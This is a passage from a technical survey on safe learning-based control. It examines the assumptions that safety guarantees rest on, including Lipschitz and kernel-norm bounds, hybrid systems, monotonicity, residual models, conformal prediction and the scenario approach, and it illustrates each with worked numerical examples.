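Controllers can create jumps too. A thermostat switches cooling on and off, and *sliding mode control* switches its input so that the state moves onto a chosen surface. Designers cannot always avoid switching, since Cortés gives a system that no continuous feedback rule can stabilise. But a jump in the controller is easier to handle than one in the physics, because the designer knows where it is. If the learning method receives both the state and the input, the function it has to learn may be Lipschitz even though the closed loop is not. Proofs that use a Lipschitz constant for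 the controller, such as the grid check for Lyapunov functions, still fail.

### A smooth system with an irregular cost

A tuning problem can violate the regularity assumption even when the dynamics are as simple as possible. Consider

x⁺ = (1.2 − θ)x

where x⁺ is the next state and θ is the gain to be tuned. The state shrinks to zero if θ lies between 0.2 and 2.2. If performance is the sum of the squared states over an infinite run, a geometric series gives

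J(θ) = x₀² / (1 − (1.2 − θ)²)

where x₀ is the starting state. With x₀ = 1, the cost grows rapidly as θ falls towards 0.2:

| Gain θ | Cost J | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.33 | −1.8 |
| 0.3 | 5.26 | −50 |
| 0.21 | 50 | −5,000 |
| 0.201 | 500 | −500,000 |

No finite Lipschitz constant, Hölder constant or norm bound under the usual kernels covers all stabilising gains, since each implies that the function is bounded on a bounded range. Fiedler and colleagues' example of the unknown function in controller tuning is the infinite-horizon cost of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a sum of squared states and inputs.

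The function looks harmless in the middle of the range, which can mislead an engineer who chooses L from the slope there. Suppose the engineer requires a cost of at most 10, starts at θ = 0.7 and assumes L = 5, nearly three times the slope at that point. The Lipschitz rule then certifies gains down to −1.03, although the system is unstable below 0.2.

Real trials are finite, and over N steps J is a polynomial in θ, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded range. For the stabilising gains, that constant is N(N − 1), which is 90 for 10 steps and 9,900 for 100. A short trial also reveals little about stability. Over 10 steps, J is about 9.2 for a gain of 0.21 and 11.0 for a gain of 0.19, although only the first gain is stabilising. A guarantee about the ten-step cost therefore does not cover what happens afterwards.

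Capping the cost works better. If the limit is 10, the designer can replace every cost above, say, 10.1 with 10.1. This loses nothing for safety, because the algorithm only has to know which gains keep the cost below the limit. The capped cost has a Lipschitz constant of about 190 to 195, even if the true cost is infinite beyond the stability boundary. However, capping creates a corner, which the smoother kernels exclude, so it suits Lipschitz methods better than kernel methods. Exploration is also slow. From θ = 0.7, the first step can cover about 0.045, while the cost reaches 10 at a gain 0.45 away.

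In this example, the reciprocal of the cost is much easier to learn. With x₀ = 1,

1/J = 1 − (1.2 − θ)²

and its slope never exceeds 2 for stabilising gains. Setting it to zero for unstable gains keeps this constant valid everywhere. The requirement J ≤ 10 becomes 1/J ≥ 0.1, and the first step from 0.7 can cover 0.325. But this works only if the cost diverges fast enough. If it grew like 1/√d at a distance d from the stability boundary, the slope of 1/J would be infinite there, so the designer has to know that the cost grows at least as fast as 1/d.

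The designer can also restrict the range of gains. Stenger and colleagues do this in their cart-pole example, where they search only between −10 and −2. Suppose the designer knows only that the coefficient, whose true value is 1.2, lies between 1.1 and 1.3. For gains between 0.5 and 1.9, the state then shrinks by at least 20 per cent per step, and J has a Lipschitz constant of about 12.3. But the same bounds imply that J never exceeds 2.8 there, so every gain in the range is known to be safe before the first trial, and learning is needed only to improve performance.

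Ordinary tuning methods tolerate failures and often assign a fixed penalty to a trial that crashes. Stenger and colleagues warn that keeping the cost smooth at the crash border may take considerable expertise. If a nearly unstable gain has a cost of 10 and a crash has a cost of 50, the Gaussian process has to fit a function with a jump of 40. Some methods instead use a separate classifier to predict crashes. This can suit a laboratory that accepts a few crashes, but a safe method cannot deliberately collect the failures needed to train the classifier.

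### Regular pieces with a jump between them

The brick and the bouncing body are smooth except at certain places. *Piecewise regularity* assumes a Lipschitz constant or norm bound within each region and allows jumps between regions. A *hybrid system* makes this structure explicit. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines one by the states where the system changes continuously, the states where it jumps, and a rule for each kind of change. Each rule can be regular even though the resulting motion is not. For a bouncing ball, the rules are free fall and a reversal of velocity at the floor.

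Comparing trajectories of such systems at the same instant can be misleading. Two balls dropped from 1.00 and 1.01 m land about 2 milliseconds apart. If each keeps half its speed when it bounces, their velocities differ by about 6.6 m/s between the two landings, although their motions are otherwise almost the same. *Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous via Hybrid Feedback Optimization* (2026) relies on a theorem that handles this by comparing trajectories in *hybrid time*, which counts jumps as well as seconds. Under certain conditions, sufficiently small errors in the rules and sets cause bounded changes in the trajectory over a finite horizon. The theorem is qualitative, so a designer still needs numerical bounds for a particular system.

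The benefit of piecewise regularity depends on what the designer knows about the switching surface, the border between regions. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² on dry concrete but at 1 m/s² on wet tiles. It needs 0.4 m to stop on concrete and 2 m on tiles.

**The surface is known.** If a map shows tiles starting 0.3 m ahead, the robot needs 0.8 m to stop. If the map could be wrong by 0.1 m, the robot should allow 1.2 m. It can also learn the braking rate on each surface separately, using the ordinary error bounds within each region.

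The drawback is that data from one region cannot be used to certify safety in the other. In the cruise-control example, a margin of at least 0.9 at a gain of 0.30 and L = 5 certified gains up to 0.48. If the margin may jump at 0.40, the certified range ends there, and the engineer needs another initial safe gain above 0.40 to certify gains on that side. Alternatively, if the margin is known to drop by at most 0.3 at the jump, the range extends to 0.42.

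Several recent guarantees rely on known switching. In *Robust Control of Uncertain Switched Affine Systems via Scenario Optimization* (2025), the controller chooses when to switch, aiming to bring the state into a set and keep it there. *A Framework for Adaptive Stabilisation of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) includes an example in which the input has an effect only within a certain region. The unknown parameter multiplies a known basis function, and the method gives a probabilistic guarantee that the state stays in that region. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), Borquez, Peng and Bansal compute safe sets for hybrid models with model uncertainty and input limits, and test their framework on a four-legged robot.

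**The surface can be sensed.** A slip sensor may detect which surface is under the robot's wheels but not the surface ahead. This solves most of the learning problem, because the robot can label each reading by surface and estimate the two braking rates separately. *A finite-sample bound for identifying partially observed linear switched systems* (2025) gives a probabilistic error bound for this kind of setting, where the system is linear in each mode and the learner observes the switching. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N data points if the true system satisfies a stability condition.

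A robot that can sense a jump in its dynamics must still plan for it before it happens. A robot on concrete might reach tiles immediately after it starts braking, so it has to keep 2 m clear unless it knows how close the next tiles can be. A walking robot's contact sensor similarly detects an impact only once it has begun. The controller therefore needs an input that is safe whether or not contact occurs before the next measurement, and sometimes no such input exists.

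Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023), in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, show that prediction can fail badly when the border between regions is unknown, even in one dimension with two regions. Suppose the learner knows only that the border lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the next state is 0.5, it could be in either region, and observing the outcome only halves the interval. An adversary can then choose the next state inside the remaining interval, and repeat this indefinitely. The total squared error over T steps is then at least T/2 on average, so the average error per step never falls below 1/2.

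Block and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the state is random enough to be unlikely to land very close to any border. Their algorithm's average error then goes to zero over time. This is useful for prediction but weak for safety. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, the state can still have up to about an 8 per cent chance of landing within 0.001 of a given border at each step, and a single wrong prediction there may cause a collision.

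Learning the border from data is also difficult. According to *Learning Continuous Neural Representation of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026), the problem is combinatorial because the learner has to identify the regions, their borders and the dynamics together. The paper adds that methods that first cut trajectories into segments are sensitive to noise. *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* (2025) assigns a mode to each sample and then fits polynomial surfaces that separate the modes. But many surfaces can separate the same samples, so the mode of an untested state between samples of two modes remains ambiguous unless the designer restricts the border's shape.

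*CHyLL* (2025) learns from recorded trajectories without being given the borders or jump rules. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) assumes the designer knows these rules except for some parameters, and estimates the parameters and jump times together. A good fit to recorded trajectories does not by itself bound the model's error. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025) shows how to enclose the true dynamics using a learned switching model, but only if a bound on the model's error is already known.

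*Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026) derives error bounds for systems with unobserved, arbitrary switching between linear modes. The standard loss for this problem compares each reading with whichever learned mode fits it best. A small loss therefore means that one of the modes predicts well, but it doesn't give the controller a way to predict which one will apply next.

The controller can plan for the worst mode, as the delivery robot does by always keeping 2 m clear. This requires a complete list of modes, or at least a limit on how bad any of them can be. If the building also has an icy ramp where the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 4 m to stop, and it cannot learn this by driving on concrete and tiles.

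## Weaker and more checkable assumptions about the unknown function

Few engineers can check a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound for an unknown function, so researchers have proposed many alternative assumptions, which they usually describe as weaker. "Weaker" can mean *broader*, which is when an assumption allows all the functions another allows and some more, or *easier to justify*, which is when an engineer has better grounds for believing it.

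A broader assumption may be little easier for an engineer to justify. A Matérn kernel allows a broader class of functions than the squared-exponential kernel, but it still requires a norm bound B. A known formula for a car's resistance is a very narrow assumption, but it may be much easier to justify.

### Bounds in one direction

The LoSBO proof uses the Lipschitz condition only to limit how far the margin can fall between a tested gain and an untested one. How fast the margin might rise doesn't matter. A *one-directional bound* therefore limits only the loss of safety. For increases in the gain, it is

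f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) − L(θ′ − θ) whenever θ′ > θ

Suppose an emergency-braking function switches on at a gain of 0.40 and immediately raises the margin by 0.5. Because of this jump, the margin has no Lipschitz constant, but it can still satisfy this condition with L = 5. If the margin at a gain of 0.30 is at least 0.9, the engineer may try any gain from 0.30 to 0.48, as before. However, the bound certifies no gain below 0.30. An engineer who started at 0.45 could not use it to move down past 0.40, where the margin drops by 0.5.

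The bound allows more functions than a Lipschitz condition only because it limits how fast the function falls as the gain increases, and not as the gain decreases. If it covered both directions, it would be an ordinary Lipschitz condition, because a sudden rise as the gain increases is a sudden fall when the gain is lowered again. The engineer still needs a value for L, but only has to rule out sudden losses as the gain increases, and may be able to do so from knowledge of the mechanism.

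Dynamics have a similar condition, the *one-sided Lipschitz condition*. For a system x′ = F(x) with one state, it is

(F(x) − F(y))(x − y) ≤ L(x − y)²

This condition limits how fast two trajectories can separate, but not how fast they can approach each other. The brick on the ramp satisfies it with L = 0, because its acceleration drops from 7.96 to −1.25 m/s² as its velocity rises through zero. The velocities of two such bricks never move further apart, so each starting velocity leads to only one trajectory. The system x′ = 2√|x| fails the condition for every L, because 2√|x| rises infinitely steeply from x = 0.

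### Monotonicity and other shapes

Many drugs become more toxic as the dose rises. If 50 mg of such a drug is safe for a group of patients, every lower dose is safe too, and nobody has to supply a constant. With several inputs, one test can show that a large region is safe. If a car stops in time from a speed of 20 with a gap of 50, it should also stop in time from any lower speed with any larger gap.

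But monotonicity alone cannot certify that a higher dose is safe, since toxicity could increase with dose and still jump at 51 mg. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) therefore combines monotonicity with the usual kernel assumption. It assumes that the lowest dose is safe and allows a higher one only if the upper bound on toxicity stays below the limit. Computing that upper bound requires a known norm bound.

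Monotonicity also lets Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm track only the highest dose known to be safe for each combination of the other variables, such as the doses of other drugs, and discard combinations that cannot contain the best treatment. They also assume an upper limit on how fast effectiveness can rise with the dose and a lower limit on how fast toxicity rises, and use these to bound *regret*, the total performance lost compared with always choosing the best safe treatment. An upper limit on how fast toxicity rises would let the algorithm certify higher doses directly, but for an increasing function such a limit is a Lipschitz constant in the dose.

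Monotonicity is more powerful for verifying a system from recorded data than for exploring. A dynamical system is monotone if a trajectory that starts at least as high as another in every component stays at least as high. In a simple traffic network, for example, starting with more cars on every road leads to at least as many cars on every road later. So if traffic from a heavily loaded start never exceeds capacity, traffic that starts lighter on every road won't either under the same conditions.

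*Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) turns this into a method for constructing barrier functions. The method computes *dominance functions* from recorded trajectories, which don't have to be safe, and searches for a weighted combination of these functions that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. It produced safety certificates for a population model and a traffic network from a small number of trajectories.

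Without disturbances, the method needs no Lipschitz constant. When unknown disturbances affect the recordings, Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues assume known constants L_x for the state and L_w for the disturbance. Two trajectories from the same start can then differ after t steps by at most

L_w D_w (1 + L_x + … + L_x^(t−1))

where D_w is the largest difference between two disturbances. With L_w = 1 and D_w = 0.1, this never exceeds 1 if L_x = 0.9, but it reaches 5.7 after 20 steps if L_x = 1.1. One theorem in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) instead assumes that the designer collected the data under the maximum disturbance. If the system is monotone in the disturbance too, such data cover every smaller disturbance, although the designer then has to know that the recordings include the worst case. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*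 considers monotone systems particularly suitable when data are limited or noisy.

Engineers can often justify monotonicity from the mechanism, but the mechanism may change. For example, harder braking shortens the stopping distance only until the wheels lock. Two readings can refute monotonicity if they are in the wrong order and differ by more than the noise allows. No finite set of readings can confirm it, for the same reason that none can confirm a Lipschitz constant.

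Another possible assumption is that the cost is *convex*, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The cost of every gain between two tested gains is then at most the higher of the two tested costs. This bound holds even in the stability example, where the cost 1/(1 − (1.2 − θ)²) has no Lipschitz constant. Gains of 0.4 and 1.9 have costs of 2.78 and 1.96, so every gain between them has a cost of at most 2.78. However, the engineer needs a safe test at each end of the interval and can't use convexity to certify gains outside it. With several gains, the settings that stabilise a system may not even form a convex set.

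Designers can also combine shape constraints with a kernel. Fiedler and colleagues cite a 2022 method of this kind, geometrically constrained kernel regression, which learns a function together with an uncertainty set. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) points out that linear constraints can be built directly into the kernel. For example, if a car responds identically to steering left and right, the kernel k(x, x′) + k(x, −x′) generates only symmetric functions, so a test on one side also provides information about the other. This assumption is narrower but may be easy to justify. The error bound still requires B.

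### Local constants and local norms

A local Lipschitz assumption covers more functions than a global one with the same constant, because the function can be steeper outside the region. But the engineer still needs to know the constant for a region before the system enters it, when there are no measurements from there.

Sometimes the engineer can get the missing constant from physics. The slope of the car's rolling resistance is 10 + v, so the engineer knows the local constant at any speed without driving at it. A known limit M on how fast the slope can change also lets the engineer bound the slope near a point where it is known. If the slope at a gain of 0.40 is −2 and M = 50, the margin cannot fall faster than 7 per unit of gain between 0.40 and 0.50.

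A norm bound can also be local. The norm of a function on a region is the smallest norm of any function in the kernel's space that agrees with it there. How much this helps depends on the kernel. For example, a single bump of norm 1 centred at a gain of 0.80, with a length scale of 0.2, has almost vanished at gains from 0 to 0.20. With the Matérn kernel for α = 1/2, its norm on that region is 0.05. With the squared-exponential kernel it is still 1, because functions in that kernel's space are analytic, so no other function in the space agrees with the bump on the region. Local norms are therefore no smaller than the global norm for functions in the squared-exponential space, but they can be finite for a function that is outside the space only because it is irregular elsewhere.

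Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu (2021), in *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers*, use local constants to control a system that may have changed abruptly, for example after a failure. Its acceleration is f(x) + g(x)u, where f and g are both unknown. They drop several common conditions:

- a Lipschitz constant for all states
- a limit on how fast the dynamics grow far from the origin
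- an advance assumption that the state stays bounded
- a nominal model, or data from before the run.

They still require known Lipschitz constants for f and g over all safe positions and a bounded set of velocities. The safe set must also be bounded, and the barrier function must have a nonzero slope near the safe set's boundary.

The algorithm records the state, acceleration and input during the run and splits each acceleration into its two unknown parts, f and g times the input. Suppose f is known to lie between −1 and 1 and g between 0.5 and 1.5 at the current state, and an input of 2 produces an acceleration of 3. Then f = 3 − 2g lies between 0 and 2, which the earlier range narrows to between 0 and 1, so g = (3 − f)/2 lies between 1 and 1.5. The algorithm uses the Lipschitz constants to extend these ranges to nearby states, as in kinky inference. It then uses the result to estimate g,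 and a controller based on this estimate acts only near the boundary of the safe set. The safety proof also requires conditions on the estimation error.

Removing the need for a global Lipschitz constant matters for ordinary physics because quadratic drag doesn't have one. Verginis and colleagues describe their assumptions as minor, and these do cover more systems than those in earlier work. But after an abrupt failure, an engineer may have little evidence for the constants of the damaged system, and a method that relies on data from the current run has no time to establish them.

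### Learning only the error of a physical model

If the designer has a simulator, the unknown component can be the *residual*, the difference between the real margin and the simulated one. Suppose the simulator predicts margins of 1.1 at a gain of 0.30 and 0.6 at 0.50. The test drive at 0.30 gave 1.0 with an error of at most 0.1, so the residual there is at least −0.2. If the residual has a Lipschitz constant of 1, it is at least −0.4 at 0.50. The real margin at 0.50 is therefore at least 0.2, and the engineer may try that gain. Applying L = 5 to the whole margin instead would give a lower bound of −0.1 at 0.50.

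However, a good model usually captures the smooth part of a function and leaves the irregular part in the residual. Suppose the real margin also has a ripple with a slope of up to 2, which the simulator omits. The constant of 5 for the whole margin changes little, but the residual's constant rises from 1 to about 3. The lower bound at 0.50 falls to −0.2, and the simulator no longer helps. A kernel with a long length scale, suited to the whole margin, may exclude the ripple. The model can also add irregularities, as when the simulated floor is 1 mm too high.

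Vignola and colleagues assume a bound B on the norm of the residual, the gap between simulator and reality. An engineer may be able to estimate this gap from earlier vehicles, which are a better source than intuition about the whole function. But engineers usually state a model's accuracy as an error in its values, for example a margin correct to within 0.2. Such an error bound can certify a first trial, but it doesn't limit the residual's slope or norm.

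### Sobolev regularity

Sobolev spaces require only a limited number of derivatives, so they are broader than the squared-exponential space. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) uses them for systems with continual random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulence. The method learns how the probability distribution of the state depends on time and on the controller's settings. The designer must supply at least one setting known to be safe, and one that allows the system to be returned to its starting conditions.

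The probability that a run is safe can be a smoother function to learn than the outcome of a single run. Suppose a car must stop before position 1, and its stopping position is θ plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome jumps from safe to unsafe when the stopping position reaches 1, but the probability of stopping safely changes gradually with θ, and its slope is at most about 4. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the maximum slope is about 40, so learning the probability helps little when the system has little noise.

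In addition to smoothness assumptions that Brogat-Motte and colleagues call mild, their safety test needs known upper bounds on the norms of the safety and reset functions. They consider this reasonable minimal knowledge and suggest using a generous overestimate when the bounds are unknown, which slows exploration. With SafeOpt, however, doubling the norm bound prevented most runs from starting. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also expect smooth dynamics to produce smooth probabilities, but they leave the formal analysis and systems with jumps to later work.

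Their guarantee limits the probability of being unsafe at each moment, not over the whole run. With a limit of 10 per cent, more than 10 per cent of runs could violate the constraint at some point, because different runs could be unsafe at different moments. In their simulation of a vehicle moving in two dimensions, strict limits left most settings unexplored. The mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70 with a limit of 10 per cent and 0.002 with no limit.

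### Functions close to a kernel's space

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) assumes that some function in the kernel's space, with norm at most B, is within ε of the unknown function everywhere. The unknown function itself no longer has to belong to the space. With the usual kernels, every continuous function satisfies this assumption for any positive ε if B is large enough.

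The measurements now come from the true function instead of its approximation, which can shift the Gaussian process mean after t readings by at most ε√t/s times σ, where s² is the noise variance in the regression. A designer who knows ε can widen the interval accordingly. The following bound on the true function combines this shift with the distance ε itself:

μ ± [(β + ε√t/s)σ + ε]

A function of norm 2.4 approximates the earlier bump of width 0.1 to within 0.05, and a function of norm 8.1 approximates it to within 0.01. After one reading of 1.0 at the bump's peak, with s = 0.1, the lower bound there is 0.28 using the first function's norm and error, and −0.21 using the second's. The cruder approximation is more useful here because its norm is smaller, but the engineer still has to know both the error ε and the norm bound B.

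Bogunovic and Krause prove bounds on regret, not on the number of unsafe trials. The difference matters most for their second algorithm, which doesn't need to know ε. It keeps the original intervals, although they may be invalid, and discards settings that appear poor. It may discard the best setting, but a nearly optimal one always remains, so the regret is limited. In a safe search, an invalid interval could permit an unsafe trial. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to Thompson sampling, which chooses settings by drawing random functions from the model, and again bounds regret.

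### Relaxed noise assumptions

Noise assumptions are often easier to check than regularity assumptions, because they concern only settings already tested. The engineer can repeat a safe trial and see how much the readings vary. If vibration makes the error 0.2 at high gains but only 0.05 at low ones, a bound that varies with the gain can use 0.05 at low gains instead of 0.2 everywhere.

Bounds can also cover several errors jointly. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) allows *ellipsoidal* bounds, such as a limit on the sum of the squared errors. If 25 readings at one gain each have an error of at most 0.1, their average could be wrong by 0.1. If their squared errors also add up to at most 0.05, the average is wrong by at most 0.045. The paper still assumes that the unknown function belongs to the RKHS.

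In December 2025, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, proposed a method that also covers noise with heavy tails, as can occur with network delays or radar. At each trial, the algorithm draws m random errors from the noise distribution and uses the largest as the bound. For a single measured function, m has to satisfy

(1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²)

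Here ν is the accepted probability that an error exceeds its bound, κ is the accepted probability that unlucky draws invalidate this claim at any trial, and t is the trial number. With ν = κ = 0.01, the algorithm needs 508 draws for the first trial and 1,425 for the hundredth. The engineer therefore needs a noise model or a large archive of errors, since repeating a test drive 508 times would be impractical.

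The probability ν applies to each trial separately, but the error bound after 100 trials depends on all 100 errors. With ν = 0.01, the chance that at least one error exceeds its bound could be as high as 63 per cent. The interval may still be valid because the bounds overstate most of the other errors, but a designer who wants certainty would need a much smaller ν and many more draws.

Generality also makes the intervals wider. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the largest draw is typically about 0.33. After 25 readings at the same gain, noise adds about 0.33 to the interval's half-width there, so repeating a trial doesn't average the noise away. Under the usual formula for light-tailed noise, it would add 0.08. The method still requires the unknown function's exact RKHS norm or a bound on it. Tokmak and colleagues tested it on synthetic functions and a simulated robot arm.

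### Comparison

| Assumption | What it newly allows | Easier to justify? | What the designer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-directional bound | Sudden increases in safety | Sometimes, from the mechanism | A constant; it certifies one direction only |
| Monotonicity | Jumps in the expected direction | Often | Another assumption to try riskier settings |
| Convex cost | Unlimited steepness near the stability boundary | Only for some known costs | Safe tests on both sides |
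| Local constant | Steep features elsewhere | Where physics supplies it | Constants for regions not yet visited |
| Bound on the residual | Any irregularity that the model captures | Often, if similar systems exist | A constant or norm bound for the model's error |
| Sobolev norm bound | Functions with few derivatives | Hardly | A norm bound |
| Approximate RKHS membership | Every continuous function | No | Both ε and B |
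| Scenario noise bound | Heavy-tailed or varying noise | Yes, if noise samples are available | A norm bound for the function |

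## Assumptions about how the data are sampled

A designer who can't justify any limit on the unknown function can instead make an assumption about how the data are sampled, as in *conformal prediction* and the *scenario approach*. These methods tolerate jumps, infinite slopes and dips of any depth because their guarantees apply to the next randomly drawn case, rather than to a particular action that the controller has chosen, as in earlier sections.

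### The next error among a hundred

Suppose an engineer has trained a model to predict the smallest margin a car will keep during a drive, given the weather and the traffic. The engineer then records 99 new drives and calculates the error for each, the predicted margin minus the measured one. A large error means the model was too optimistic. Assume that these 99 errors and the error on the next drive are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable.

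*Split conformal prediction* turns this assumption into an error bound:

- Under exchangeability, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. (Ties only make the bound safer.)
- Its rank is therefore 95 or lower with a probability of 95 per cent.
- If its rank is 95 or lower, at most 94 of the 99 recorded errors are smaller, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest of them.

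There is therefore a probability of at least 95 per cent that the next error is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 0.2, the next drive's margin is at least the prediction minus 0.2 with the same probability. In general, with n recorded errors and an accepted failure probability α, the engineer uses the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than 19 errors, the rank for 95 per cent is higher than n, so the bound is infinite.

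"Split" means that the engineer trains the model on one set of drives and measures its errors on another, because errors on the training data tend to be too small. The proof makes no assumption about the model or the margin. The margin may contain a narrow dip that no finite data set can rule out, but drives that land in the dip count towards the permitted 5 per cent.

### What the 95 per cent averages over

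The probability is an average over drives, so the bound can fail every time under particular conditions. Suppose the model's error is 1.0 on the 2 per cent of drives that are on ice and 0.1 on all others. About 95 per cent of the time, a sample of 99 drives contains at most four icy ones, so the 95th smallest error is 0.1. The bound then covers 98 per cent of drives, more than the guaranteed 95 per cent, but fails on every icy one.

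Selecting drives by their predictions causes a similar problem. Suppose the bound is 0.2 and the engineer allows only drives with a predicted margin of at least 0.2. At most 5 per cent of all drives are then both allowed and unsafe. But if only 10 per cent of drives are allowed, up to half of those could be unsafe.

The probability also averages over possible sets of calibration data. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage may be above or below 95 per cent, and has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being below 90 per cent.

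*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes average guarantees as natural for deciding whether to deploy a controller across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular context. A guarantee for each context requires further assumptions or wider bounds.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach helps a designer choose a plan that is safe under most random disturbances. Suppose a car's predictive controller must choose a braking force for each of the next five time steps while gusts of wind push the car. The designer samples N sequences of gusts, called *scenarios*, and finds the plan that minimizes the controller's objective while satisfying the constraints in every scenario. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes this use of sampled disturbances.

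The guarantee is easiest to derive with one decision variable. Suppose the designer sets a safety distance equal to the largest of N sampled prediction errors, which is the smallest distance that covers them all. The probability that a new error exceeds this distance is above ε only if all N samples fell among the smallest 1 − ε fraction of possible errors, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N.

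If there are d decision variables and the problem is *convex*, at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and removing any other leaves it unchanged. (For each scenario, convexity requires any weighted average of two acceptable plans to be acceptable too.) The chance that the plan's violation probability exceeds ε is then at most

Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i)

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) attributes this result to a 2008 paper by Campi and Garatti. The designer chooses N to keep the sum below a small number β. A simpler condition that is always sufficient is

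N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With five decision variables, ε = 1 per cent and β = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 200 × (13.816 + 5), so the designer needs 3,764 scenarios. Solving the exact sum for N instead gives about 2,330.

Here ε is the limit on how often the plan fails under new gusts, and β is the chance that an unlucky sample produced a plan that fails more often than ε. Reducing β to 10⁻⁹ adds only about 1,380 scenarios to the simpler bound, whereas reducing ε to 0.1 per cent raises the total to 37,632.

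The bound holds for any distribution of disturbances, but *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) assumes that the samples are independent, the problem is convex, and every sampled problem has a unique solution. Many driving problems are not convex, because a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right but would hit it by following the average of the two plans.

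*Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design* (2023) applies the approach to barrier functions. If a designer samples states instead of disturbances, a violation level of 1 per cent allows the barrier condition to fail on 1 per cent of states. A car that passes through thousands of states may cross that region on every drive. To rule this out, designers usually add a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between the samples.

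### How a new controller invalidates old errors

Both methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Feedback undermines this assumption because a controller helps determine which states the system visits. If the engineer uses recorded errors to design a new controller, the car visits different states, where the model makes different errors. This is called *policy-induced distribution shift* (a policy is the rule a controller uses to choose its inputs).

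Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which the shift turns a safe system into an unsafe one. The state x must stay at or above 0 and starts at a random point between 0 and 1. The model is x′ = u, but the true dynamics are

x′ = −(1 + x)u

so the model has the wrong sign for the effect of the input. Suppose the engineer records runs of one second with u = −1 throughout. The state rises in all of them, so every run is safe. The model's error has size (2 + x)|u|, and the conformal bound on the largest error in a run, at 90 per cent, is about 6.16 with ample data.

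The engineer now puts this bound into a barrier controller. With the simplest version of the barrier rule, the controller must apply u ≥ 6.16 − x to counter an error of up to 6.16. This input is at least 5.16 everywhere in the starting range, and it pushes the true state towards the boundary. From any starting point, the state becomes unsafe within 0.14 seconds. The conformal calculation was correct for the old controller, but the model's errors under the new one are about twice the bound or more.

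A subtler failure is more plausible than a reversed sign in the calibration data, which an engineer would probably notice. For example, the new controller might brake harder than in any recorded drive, and the tyres might start to slip. Recording new data under the new controller does not immediately solve the problem, because the new errors change the bound, and the new bound changes the controller again.

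### Calibrating whole runs

One way to keep the cases exchangeable is to ensure that the controller cannot influence the errors. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) does this for a vehicle moving among pedestrians by assuming that the vehicle's motion does not change the distribution of the pedestrians' paths. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and a predictive controller keeps the vehicle outside a conformal region around each prediction.

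Errors at successive moments of one walk are related and usually grow with time, so they are not exchangeable. Lindemann and colleagues therefore treat each recorded walk as one case. To keep the total probability of failure across 20 time steps to 5 per cent, they allow 0.25 per cent for each step. With 2,000 calibration walks, the bound at each step is the 1,996th smallest error for that step. This method needs at least 399 walks. Using only the largest error in each walk lowers the minimum to 19, but one bound then has to cover both early and late steps.

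The method also uses a Lipschitz constant, but for the safety constraint, which the designer knows. The constant is 1 because moving a pedestrian by one metre changes the distance to the vehicle by at most one metre.

In one simulation, 498 of 500 test walks stayed inside their regions, well above the required 95 per cent. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the car violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. For that test, Lindemann and colleagues let the controller violate the safety constraints when necessary and used the smallest of several error bounds, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. They also recorded the test walks in advance, so the pedestrians could not react to the car. The results support the calibration but do not test the assumption that pedestrians ignore the car.

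Another option is to test the finished controller on new runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with starting states drawn independently from the distribution expected in use. If k of N runs fail, a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution describes the remaining uncertainty about the probability of a safe run. Because the final controller generates these runs, there is no distribution shift between calibration and use. But the engineer has to run the controller many times before knowing how safe it is, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

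### Reweighting old data

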